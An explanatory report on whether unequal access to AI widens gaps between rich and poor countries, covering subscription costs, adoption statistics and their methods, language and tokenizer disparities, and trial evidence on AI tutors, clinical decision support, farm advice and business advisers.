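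A low-income country with few data centres can have reasonable access to AI for everyday use but still have little bargaining power and be vulnerable to other countries' decisions. For people at home or in small businesses, price is usually a more immediate obstacle than the lack of local data centres.

### What a subscription costs

A chatbot subscription priced at 20 dollars a month costs 240 dollars a year. The World Bank's *FY27 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* defines low-income countries as those with an average income of at most 1,175 dollars per person, and high-income countries as those with more than 14,375 dollars. The subscription therefore costs at least 20 percent of average income in every low-income country and less than 1.7 percent in every high-income one. In a country with an average income of 50,000 dollars, it costs about 0.5 percent.

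If the company offered a cheaper plan at five dollars a month, a year's subscription would cost 60 dollars, which is at least 5 percent of average income in a low-income country and at most 0.4 percent in a high-income one. Many more people could afford it, but if the price were the same everywhere, it would still take up at least twelve times as large a share of income in the poorer country. Only a lower price for poorer countries would narrow that ratio.

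A free chatbot plan still requires an internet connection. Using a text chatbot costs almost nothing extra for someone who already pays for mobile data, but someone who is offline has to buy a data plan first. At the median price in the least developed countries, 6.1 percent of average income, this would cost about 72 dollars a year in a country at the low-income ceiling, not including the phone. Using a free chatbot would therefore cost this person more than the five-dollar plan costs someone who is already connected.

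Free plans are the best evidence that AI is not simply too expensive for poor countries, but they usually limit use and often give less access to the strongest models. Companies can also tighten the limits or end the plans at any time. Equal access to a free chatbot would be a real gain for a student in Malawi, but a student in Germany who can pay would often still have a better one.

These percentages are national averages, and ITU notes that affordability also varies within countries. A farmer earning half the average income in a country at the low-income ceiling would spend about 41 percent of a year's income on the 20-dollar monthly subscription.

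## Unequal use: who uses AI, how much and in which languages

The warning's second premise is that people in different countries use AI unequally because their access is unequal. Microsoft estimates that 28.8 percent of working-age people in the "Global North" used a generative AI tool in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2 percent in the "Global South", according to a September 2026 report by the Thai news agency InfoQuest. The gap is easy to confirm, but it is less clear whether unequal access explains it or whether it is growing.

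These averages are a weak guide to the poorest countries, because most of the people in Microsoft's South live in middle-income countries. The South covers most of Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia, while the North consists of wealthy industrialised countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Microsoft's figures, puts the rate at 15.6 percent in Brazil, 14.2 percent in India and 7.8 percent in Kenya. Rates also vary widely within Africa. IT-Online reported that South Africa's had reached 23.1 percent by early 2026.

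### How Microsoft estimates adoption

Few countries survey AI use, so Microsoft estimates it from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to the company. The data show what share of users visited any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Microsoft multiplies that share by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet, and scales the result up to include phones.

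Suppose 20 percent of a country's Windows users visit an AI tool and 30 percent of its people have a computer or tablet. That makes 6 percent of the population AI users on those devices. If phones in that country carry 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, Microsoft assumes that 9 percent use AI on a phone. The total is 15 percent, or 14.5 percent after subtracting an estimated overlap of 0.5 points.

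Most of that total depends on the assumption that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their other web use. This assumption matters more in poorer countries, where people mainly go online by phone. Two other adjustments also affect the estimates for these countries. Microsoft assumes that at least a tenth of people in every country have a computer, which raises the estimate, and it replaces unusually high phone ratios with a regional average, which lowers it.

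Microsoft gives a country its region's average when it has too little data, so many of the poorest countries have no separate estimate. Citizen Digital's *Kenya leads AI use in East Africa, but still below global average* shows that Uganda, Tanzania, Burundi, Somalia and South Sudan all had a rate of exactly 6.8 percent in the second half of 2025. Misra and colleagues' data imply the absurd result that 55 percent of Burundi's internet users use AI, more than in France, because the paper divides a regional average by Burundi's very small online population.

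The measure also does not show how much people use AI. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that one visit in the period counts the same as daily use.

### Is the gap widening?

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and the second-quarter edition both say that it is. The answer depends on whether one measures the gap as a difference in percentage points (the North's rate minus the South's) or as a ratio (the North's rate divided by the South's).

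| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the difference grew by half a point while the ratio fell from 1.79 to 1.78. Because the published rates are rounded, the ratio may not have fallen, but it clearly did not rise much. Over the whole period, the difference grew by more than 25% and the ratio hardly changed.

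The same choice affects comparisons of how fast adoption is growing. Microsoft says that adoption in early 2026 grew more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, which is correct in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3). Relative to each group's starting level, adoption grew by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South. In the following quarter, relative growth was slightly faster in the South, at about 5.2 percent against 4.7 percent.

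The gap in AI use is widening in percentage points, but mostly not as a ratio. For a warning about incomes, the difference in points is the more useful measure. If AI raised every user's income by 5 percent, and users started with average incomes, average income would rise by 1.44 percent in the North and 0.81 percent in the South. The difference of 0.63 points is 5 percent of the 12.6-point gap in use. Incomes could therefore drift apart even if the ratio stayed constant. But the half point added to the gap in the latest quarter would increase the difference in income growth by only 0.025 points.

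A widening gap in percentage points is also normal while a technology is spreading. If poorer countries follow the same path a few years later, the gap grows at first, then shrinks once richer countries run short of new users. At the latest quarter's pace, the South would reach the North's current rate in about four years, but the estimates span only a year and a half, which is too short to show whether it will.

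### How much of the gap is due to access

Microsoft attributes the gap to differences in electricity, internet access and digital skills. It put internet use in the first quarter of 2026 at 90.1 percent in the North and 65.7 percent in the South. As a rough check, dividing its AI adoption rates by these figures suggests that about 31 percent of internet users in the North used AI, compared with 23 percent in the South. If internet use in the South rose to the North's level and the share of its internet users who use AI stayed the same, about 21 percent of people there would use AI, and the gap would fall from 12.1 percentage points to 6.4.

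By this arithmetic, internet access accounts for about half of the gap. This is a rough estimate, because people who are offline today might use AI less than those already online, even if they had a connection. The rest of the gap must come from factors such as skills, income, language and the kinds of work people do.

Misra and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to AI use in the countries with the lowest internet use is access, not a lack of demand. Among countries with data of their own, an average of 23 percent of people online used AI in the 15 with the lowest internet use, compared with 20 percent in the others. In Zambia, 12 percent of the working-age population used AI, but the rate among people online was 34 percent.

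This may not hold as more people come online. Where few people have internet access, those who do are likely to be younger, richer and better educated than those who don't, and the paper accepts that later users may have weaker digital skills. The calculation also depends on internet figures that ITU often revises upwards. If internet users in these 15 countries were undercounted as badly as those in low-income countries apparently were in ITU's 2025 estimates, the 23 percent would fall to about 18 percent.

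In the World Bank paper *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024), Liu and Wang estimated generative AI use from visits to AI websites and found that low-income countries produced less than 1 percent of the traffic. In a 2025 update, Liu and colleagues estimated that 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, but only 0.7 percent of those in low-income countries did. The two middle-income groups were much closer to the bottom than the top, at 4.7 percent (lower-middle) and 5.8 percent (upper-middle). These are shares of people already online, so a lack of internet access cannot explain the differences.

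The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Misra and colleagues' 15 countries include Pakistan, Guatemala and Côte d'Ivoire, none of which is a low-income country. They left out many low-income countries because Microsoft had only regional averages for them. The traffic data can also miss people who use an app rather than a website, and a count of ChatGPT users leaves out most of China, where the service is not officially available. Misra and colleagues add that a few heavy users can push very small countries such as Suriname to the top of a traffic ranking. Even so, these faults are very unlikely to explain the difference between 0.7 percent and about 24 percent. In the poorest countries, getting people online will probably not be enough to close the gap in AI use.

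### Why Kenya can be first or near the bottom

A survey by the research company GWI found that 97.5 percent of internet users in Kenya had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate among 54 countries. Maputo Fast Forward's *Kenya tops global ranking for Artificial Intelligence use* gives rates of 71.5 percent for the United States and 62.8 percent for the United Kingdom. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, compared the Kenyan figure with the 8.7 percent in another major report, and Microsoft's estimate for late 2025 was 8.1 percent.

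Part of the discrepancy arises because the survey covers people online, while Microsoft's rate covers everyone of working age. Microsoft's data imply that about 36 percent of Kenyans were online, and 97.5 percent of that group is 35 percent of the population, still more than four times Microsoft's estimate.

The definition of AI probably explains much of the rest. As Reframed's *South Africa's AI adoption is outpacing the continent* explains, the survey counts the AI summary above Google search results and background AI features in design software. Microsoft counts visits to separate tools such as ChatGPT. People who answer online surveys are also likely to be keener internet users than average, especially in a country where most people are offline. The survey is decent evidence that connected Kenyans are enthusiastic about AI, but not that Kenyans as a whole use it more than Americans do.

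### Faster growth from a low base

OpenAI's data appear to contradict the claim that poorer countries are falling behind. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) examines the service's growth and the content of a sample of messages. OpenAI's summary of the study reported that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

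This is good news, but high growth rates are easier to reach from a low base. If adoption doubles from 1 to 2 percent in a poor country and rises by a quarter, from 30 to 37.5 percent, in a rich one, it grows four times as fast in the poor country. The rich country's adoption rate falls from 30 times the poor country's to about 19 times, but the gap between them widens from 29 percentage points to 35.5. OpenAI's finding and Microsoft's can therefore both be true.

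The AI company Anthropic measures how much people in each country use its Claude chatbot. Its usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means that use is in proportion to population. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

Use rises with income, but less than proportionally. Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per person used Claude, on average, 0.7 percent more per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the GDP per person of another would use Claude about five times as much per person.

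The next edition, from Anthropic (2026), used data from November 2025. According to a summary by Todor on a forum for investment professionals, it found no sign that the gaps between countries were closing or growing. This fits the nearly constant ratio in Microsoft's data better than the growing difference in percentage points.

Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, divided Anthropic's data into three income groups and found that the link between national income and AI use largely disappeared among middle-income countries. Some weakening is to be expected, because incomes vary less within a group and so can explain less of the variation in use. But if countries with similar incomes can use AI to very different degrees, schools, languages, industries and government policy may explain some of the difference.

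In all these sources, people in richer countries use AI more and people in the poorest countries use it least. The sources differ on the trend mainly because some measure the number of users, some the speed of growth and some the volume of use.

### Trying a tool and relying on it

A person who asked a chatbot one question in three months and a programmer who runs AI agents all day count equally in an adoption rate. If AI use affects incomes, heavy use should matter far more than occasional use, and it is probably distributed more unequally.

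Comparing Anthropic's index with Microsoft's rates gives some support to the idea that countries differ more in how much people use AI than in how many people use it. By Microsoft's 2025 estimates, working-age Canadians were 2.4 times as likely as Indians to use AI. By Anthropic's index, Canadians used Claude almost 11 times as much per person. Claude is only one product, popular with programmers, and Indians may prefer its competitors, so the true gap in AI use per person could be much smaller. Still, the gap in heavy use is probably larger than the gap in users, because heavy use usually requires a computer, a paid plan and a job that can use the output.

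By mid-2025, more than 70 percent of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to work, according to a classification by Chatterji and colleagues. Asking about a child's fever can matter more than polishing a work email, but because so much use is unrelated to work, adoption rates are a poor guide to productivity.

People in poorer countries also seem to use AI differently at work. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reported that workers in wealthier countries mainly used Claude to assist them, while people in lower-income countries more often handed it whole tasks. The researchers thought it was too early to say what this meant for jobs. Early users in a poor country may include unusually many freelance programmers. If so, the pattern would change as more people began to use AI.

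Agents could quickly widen the gap in heavy use. Microsoft counted 83,000 proposed code changes associated with AI agents on its GitHub platform in May 2025, and 2.3 million in March 2026. That is about a 28-fold increase in ten months. The number of AI users worldwide grew far less, so an adoption rate would barely reflect the change. Microsoft did not break down the figures by income group, so they don't show how much of this activity came from poorer countries.

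Free plans narrow the gap in basic use much more than the gap in advanced use. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its cheaper paid plans. Such an offer can bring in millions of users, but it excludes the company's most expensive models and tools. A firm in Germany can pay for agents that work for hours at a time, while a firm in Malawi with a free account will soon reach the account's limits.

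### Why models do worse in some languages

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for a model to learn from. Models learn mostly from text on the internet, where English is by far the most common language. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, but far less than 1 percent of web pages are written in it. The text that does exist in a low-resource language may be unrepresentative, with a lot of religious writing and poor machine translation but very little about crop diseases or tax forms. Developers also have fewer native speakers to correct the model's answers and fewer tests to reveal its mistakes.

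However, a model can use what it learns in one language when it writes in another. It can pick up a fact about malaria from English text and state it in Swahili, if it has learned enough Swahili. Models can therefore improve in a language even when the amount of text in that language has hardly grown.

Japan's experience suggests that AI use can increase when models get better at the local language. Microsoft reports that the scores of OpenAI's models in Japanese on MMLU, a widely used test of school and professional knowledge, rose from about 50 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80 percent with GPT-4o. The gap with English fell from 20 points to 9. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5's scores in the two languages differed by no more than two points. Japan's adoption rate grew by 34 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and South Korea's grew by 43 percent.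 Other things changed at the same time, including government policy and the tools themselves, so better language performance may explain only part of the growth.

Japan is also rich and has an enormous amount of digital text, so it is a poor guide to what will happen in Yoruba. OpenAI's own test results for GPT-5, from August 2025, cover 14 languages other than English. The model answered roughly 90 percent of questions correctly in most of them, 88 percent in Swahili and about 81 percent in Yoruba. A user would get about twice as many wrong answers in Yoruba as in Spanish. This gap is barely visible in the average for all 14 languages, which was about 89 percent.

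Downloadable open-weight models have had more trouble with African languages than commercial models have. *IrokoBench*, by Adelani and colleagues, tests models on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge in 17 African languages, with questions that human translators prepared. The best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, scored only 63 percent as high as GPT-4o, the best commercial model. Translating the questions into English first helped some of the larger models, which suggests that part of their difficulty was understanding the questions and not a lack of knowledge. Gemma 2 and GPT-4o are now old, and newer models have probably improved on these scores. But governments that plan to rely on an open-weight model for independence should test it in the languages their citizens speak before they choose it.

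High scores on translated exams can also mislead. MMLU has many questions about American law and history, and translating them into Yoruba does not make them useful to a Nigerian farmer. Exams are a poor measure of how well a model handles speech, which matters most to people who cannot read.

### Why the same sentence can cost more

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common chunks of characters. Companies that sell access to a model usually charge developers by the token. The software builds its list of tokens by starting with very small units and repeatedly joining the pairs that occur together most often in a large body of text. If that text is mostly English, frequent English words become single tokens, while words in other languages remain in pieces.

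The writing system can make this worse. Computers store an English letter as one byte, the basic unit of digital text, but a character in the script used for Amharic takes three. The Amharic greeting "selam" has three characters, so it takes nine bytes. If the software has learned no useful byte combinations for the script, it could need up to nine tokens for the word, while the English equivalent needs one.

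In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Petrov and colleagues compared translations of the same text and found that their token counts differed by a factor of up to 15. Developers can reduce these differences by including more languages when they build the list of tokens. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for a sample sentence. With the old tokenizer, the sentence took 145 tokens in Gujarati and 27 in English, or 5.4 times as many in Gujarati. With the new one, it took 33 and 24, or 1.4 times as many.

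This matters most to people who build services. Suppose a farm-advice service sends 100,000 answers a month, each of which would take 1,000 tokens in English, and a million tokens cost 10 dollars. The answers would cost 1,000 dollars a month in English, about 5,400 dollars at the old Gujarati ratio and about 1,400 dollars at the new one. The extra tokens also take more time to generate and use up more of the limited amount of text that a model can process at once.

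People with free or flat-rate chatbot accounts do not pay these costs directly, though they could still reach their usage limits sooner if those limits are based on computing used. For ordinary users, a wrong or awkward answer is likely to be a bigger problem than the number of tokens.

### Counting languages and counting speakers

Well over half of the world's people speak English or one of the 14 languages in OpenAI's test as a first or second language. These 15 are about 0.2 percent of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages, so counting languages overstates how many people AI leaves out.

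The same contrast appears within Nigeria, which has more than 500 languages. A model that handled only Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo would cover less than 1 percent of them but serve more than half of Nigerians in their own language. Conversely, adding 100 languages with 100,000 speakers each would make a company's list of supported languages look far more impressive but reach only 10 million more people, or about 0.1 percent of humanity.

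Counting speakers also has problems, because many people speak their second language only at a basic level. A market trader who can bargain in English may not be able to describe chest pain in it or judge whether a chatbot's advice makes sense. Daepp and Slaughter found that people often switch to English where models handle local languages badly, but this applies only to those who can switch. People who speak only a small language are more likely to be rural, older and poor, and they often have the fewest doctors, teachers and officials who speak their language.

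Companies can mean very different things when they list a language as "supported". The chatbot may have menus in that language, the model may produce passable sentences in it, or native speakers may have tested its medical advice. It would be more useful to count the people who can get an accurate answer, by text or by voice, in a language they know well. That count would require tests in many more languages, and those tests depend on local data and paid speakers.

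## Whether AI use brings better services and incomes in poorer countries

The warning's third premise is that using AI brings real gains. Without them, a gap in AI use would not matter. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose who gets an AI tool. With enough people in each group, the groups should start out alike, so the tool is the most likely cause of any later difference. So far, AI has done best in schools. In clinics, it has improved clinicians' written plans more clearly than patients' health, and a trial among Kenyan business owners found no average gain in revenue or profits.

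### Tutoring in schools

The strongest trial took place in Sierra Leone, a low-income country, in late 2025. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), written with the organisation Fab AI, reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools. In half of the classes, teachers used the Gemini chatbot in two of the four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs with its Guided Learning feature, which mostly responds with leading questions instead of answers. The other classes had ordinary lessons. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, tested everyone before and after.

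Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the other classes, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the year group to about the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or almost twice as large. Of the 1,637 pupils listed at the final test in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, 1,423 have results from both tests. The missing results would bias the estimate only if different kinds of pupils were missing from the two groups.

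The comparison is fair in most respects. Gemini replaced normal lessons, so extra teaching time cannot explain the gain, and teachers in both groups had the same training. But the AI came with tablets or computers, pair work and a set lesson structure, and the trial cannot separate the AI's effect from the effects of these other changes. Google was also testing its own product, although it registered its analysis plan in advance.

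*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a World Bank after-school programme at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Pupils aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4, an older model. They had twelve 90-minute English sessions over six weeks. Teachers supplied the opening prompt and kept pupils on task.

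Pupils who won a place in the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who lost the draw. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in an ordinary school exam that covered the whole year's course. However, the programme gave them up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, so some of the gain may come from extra practice that an after-school club without AI could also have provided.

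The largest effect comes from the oldest software, a maths tutor called Rori that pupils use through a messaging app. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) describes a trial in which pupils at five schools in Ghana used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week between February and August 2023, while pupils at six similar schools did not. De Simone and colleagues give the effect as 0.36 standard deviations. All 11 schools belonged to one operator, Rising Academies, and with so few schools, a single very good maths teacher could noticeably change the result.

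Google estimates that its gain equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning in low- and middle-income countries, and De Simone and colleagues put theirs at 1.5 to 2 years. These figures seem very large for a few weeks' work, partly because pupils in many of these countries learn so little in an ordinary year. De Simone and colleagues also project that a full school year of the programme would produce a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. That assumes later sessions would help as much as early ones, which seems unlikely.

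Chatbots can also set pupils back. De Simone and colleagues cite a four-session trial in Türkiye in which a chatbot could improve maths results but harm later learning if pupils relied on it too heavily. A version with instructions designed to protect learning did better. In Sierra Leone, only about 2 percent of Gemini's messages gave the solution directly.

### Advice for clinicians

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics that Penda Health, a private company, runs in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see the patients there. OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks their notes in the background as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. If the signal is red, the officer has to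 read a warning before going on.

The researchers gave the tool to 52 clinical officers and withheld it from 51, then followed their patients for 14 days. Among the 9,347 patients in the analysis, treatment failed for 2.2 percent of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. The two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. After adjustment, they estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit within two weeks is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

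The tool did improve what clinicians wrote. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The saving is promising, but the four cents exclude the cost of building the tool and supporting its users.

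An earlier study at Penda found much the same contrast. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of patients in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

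Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a useful tool may barely change average outcomes. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a Nairobi clinical officer who noticed a sign of a heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. The officer credited AI Consult and said that on any other day the child would have gone home. Such cases could matter a great deal, but they are rare. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

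A less favourable explanation is that when a clinician fails to record a symptom, it is missing from the notes that both the reviewers and the AI rely on. A study at two Nigerian clinics, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem by having a doctor examine the same patients. Health workers wrote a care plan, read an AI model's comments and could then revise the plan. The researchers compared both versions with the doctor's own plan and with laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infections.

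The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. On average, the revised plans were not significantly closer to the doctor's or better at detecting the three conditions. But academic physicians who later reviewed a selected sample of cases saw signs of better care for long-term risks. Abaluck and colleagues concluded that such tools are not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries.

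AI does better on written cases than with real patients. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial with 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, found that access to GPT-4o significantly improved their performance on standard case descriptions. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* found that models gave better answers than local clinicians in Rwanda, even in Kinyarwanda, and that each answer cost less than one five-hundredth as much. But a written case already contains the relevant facts, which a clinician would have to find in a short appointment.

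A review for the World Bank found 9,762 studies of AI in healthcare, but only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in low-resource settings, and just 17 measured its causal effect on health, quality or efficiency.

### Farming and government services

Better advice could raise poor people's incomes most directly in farming, but the evidence on generative AI is weak. Users of Virtual Agronomist, an AI service in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times as high as those of neighbours who did not use it. The World Bank warns that this comparison may be misleading, because farmers who choose to use such a service may be better managers or already have easier access to fertiliser and seed.

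In a survey of farmers who use the FarmerChat chatbot, 70 percent said they had applied its recommendations within 30 days, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026). However, Digital Green developed the chatbot, and farmers who follow its advice do not necessarily harvest more.

The most encouraging randomised evidence comes from Ama Krushi, a phone service in the Indian state of Odisha that delivers farming advice for as little as 15 cents per farmer a year. According to the World Bank, a 2025 evaluation found that the service improved farming practices, increased harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. But Ama Krushi began in 2018 as a mobile advice service and added AI later, so the result is stronger evidence for cheap, well-timed phone advice than for chatbots.

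Researchers are now testing chatbots more rigorously. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is a registered trial of FarmerChat with about 3,000 participants in 600 Kenyan villages. It measures farm productivity and household income over two seasons and runs until March 2027. Another trial began in June 2026 in 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria, and one in Ethiopia is due to end in 2028. None of the three has reported results.

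Governments in poorer countries mostly use a different kind of AI, which predicts a number or category from past data. This can help people who never use AI themselves. In Sierra Leone, a system that manages medical supplies increased access to essential medicines by 19 percent, according to the World Bank. Kenya's courts use an algorithm to match more than 10,000 cases a year with mediators. Most cases now get a mediator within a day, down from as many as ten days. The courts forecast that the algorithm will raise the share of cases resolved by up to 8 percent.

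A cash programme in Bangladesh shows why such systems need testing against conventional methods. The government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to send money to the poorest 21 percent of households in the programme area, and researchers trained a model to identify them from mobile phone records. The model found 32 percent of these households, somewhat more than the 21 percent a lottery would have found, while a conventional survey of household possessions found 52 percent. A similar method had worked better in Togo during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government needed to send money quickly without visiting anyone. In Bangladesh, phone use was a poor guide to poverty, and some poor households had no phone records.

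### Equal access, unequal results

The main trial of AI advice for small firms covered 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya over five months. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen business owners a GPT-4 adviser that they could message on WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide (*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*).

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profits. But it made businesses that were already doing badly perform nearly 10 percent worse, and it may have made stronger ones perform more than 15 percent better. The second figure is less certain, but the difference between the groups was large.

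The weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they chose to follow different advice. A chatbot might, for example, suggest lower prices, more advertising and a new product. An owner who knows the business well may recognise that a price cut would wipe out the profit and try the new product instead, while a less experienced owner may cut prices. The researchers described the owner's judgement as the key factor in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, their article about the experiment in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

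Suppose two shops make monthly profits of 100 and 200 dollars, and both owners start using the same AI adviser at the same price. If the weaker shop's profit then falls by 10 percent and the stronger shop's rises by 15 percent, they make 90 and 230 dollars. The stronger shop now makes about 2.6 times as much as the weaker one, up from twice as much. Giving everyone access to AI could therefore increase inequality within a country.

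The school trials show a milder version of this pattern. In Sierra Leone, the benefit was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each additional standard deviation in a pupil's earlier score. If an average pupil gained about 0.26, one who started a standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, and one who started a standard deviation above gained about 0.45. Google suspects that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills held the weaker pupils back. In Nigeria, pupils at every level gained, but pupils with better grades and pupils from better-off families gained more. Girls started behind boys but gained more than they did, so AI does not always favour people who are already ahead.

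### What decided whether AI helped

In Sierra Leone and Nigeria, teachers chose or supplied the starting prompts, watched what pupils did and led a discussion afterwards. This probably kept pupils on task and stopped them copying answers. Because of this guidance, the results are weak evidence of how a teenager would do alone with a chatbot at home. In the Ghanaian trial, pupils worked independently and teachers mainly helped with technical problems, which suggests that close guidance is not always essential. But the sessions took place in a supervised study period, so these pupils still had more structure than most people who download an app.

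Penda's experience shows that a tool's benefits depend heavily on whether it fits into people's work. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to request feedback, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. Penda rebuilt the tool to check every visit automatically and interrupt only for serious problems. Penda also learned that warnings had to arrive before the clinician explained the treatment to the patient, because changing the explanation afterward was awkward. Korom and colleagues found a larger effect after an introductory period, once Penda had begun actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

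Even well-timed advice helps only if people can tell when to follow it. Health workers in the Nigerian clinics were only slightly more likely to follow advice that agreed with the doctor than advice that didn't, so they needed to reject more of the bad advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated about 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice completely in 20 percent of these cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent, and would probably have done better to follow more of the good advice.

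People also need the means to act on what AI tells them, since a tool that spots a disease does little good if no test or treatment follows. Among the Kenyan patients whom records classified as at risk of diabetes, only 5 to 6 percent were tested for it, whether or not their officer had AI. Fewer than a quarter of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment. Cost may be one reason, though clinicians sometimes want a second blood pressure reading before they prescribe. The trial in northern Nigeria may provide evidence on the same problem in farming, because it measures what farmers spend on fertiliser as well as what they harvest.

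### From trials to national programmes

Most of these trials were short, and only the business trial measured income.

| Trial | AI model | Length | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Sierra Leone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro (both 2025) | 8 weeks | Test scores |
| English, Nigeria | GPT-4 (2023) | 6 weeks | Test scores |
| Maths, Ghana | Rori, as of 2023 | About 7 months | Test scores |
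| AI Consult, Kenya | GPT-4o (2024) | 14 days per patient | Treatment failure |
| Business adviser, Kenya | GPT-4 (2023) | 5 months | Revenue and profits |

Higher test scores may lead to better jobs, but only if pupils keep what they have learned and employers need it. Testing this would take years. In the clinics, two weeks is too short to show whether controlling a patient's blood pressure prevents a stroke. A short trial can also miss harms. Agweyu and colleagues say that clinicians who rely on AI could lose some of their own skill.

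A national programme would also reach places less favourable than the study sites. The Nigerian researchers chose schools that had computer labs, and 52 percent of eligible pupils volunteered. Penda already had electronic records, regular audits and better care than many Kenyan clinics. Its high standards may have left less room for AI to help, so a rural clinic could benefit more if it has reliable power and someone to maintain the system. Programmes may also become more expensive, since AI companies are currently selling below cost to gain customers, according to the World Bank.

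*AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, warns that many projects may never grow beyond a pilot. In 2012, Uganda's government temporarily banned new mobile health pilots because so many overlapped. Projects are most likely to reach a large scale through governments, but only 10.7 percent of AI trials in the economists' registry involve one, compared with 14.1 percent of all trials. Ama Krushi shows that expansion is possible. It had about 3 million farmers when the Odisha government took it over in 2022 and has since passed 7 million. Its basic service was cheap and simple and worked on ordinary phones.

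### Would newer models do better?

AI has improved a lot since GPT-4, so a disappointing result from 2023 or 2024 may be out of date. The average AI trial in the registries CGD examined was planned to last 11.3 months, long enough for more than three generations of models to come out. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a benchmark for its time and expect newer models to reason better.

This objection is strongest where the AI's own mistakes caused the problem. A stronger model might give a clinician fewer wrong suggestions, or prompt the clinician for a missing symptom before giving advice. It might also prompt a shopkeeper for costs and savings before recommending a price cut. Better speech recognition could help farmers who cannot read, and better image recognition could help those who need to show a photograph of a diseased leaf.

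It is weaker where people did not act on advice that was already good. Even if a better model raised the share of appropriate warnings at Penda from 92 to 100 percent, officers might still not follow them, and patients might still be unable to pay for tests. The strongest model may also be too slow for a clinic. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because a slower model's warning could arrive after the clinician had decided what to do.

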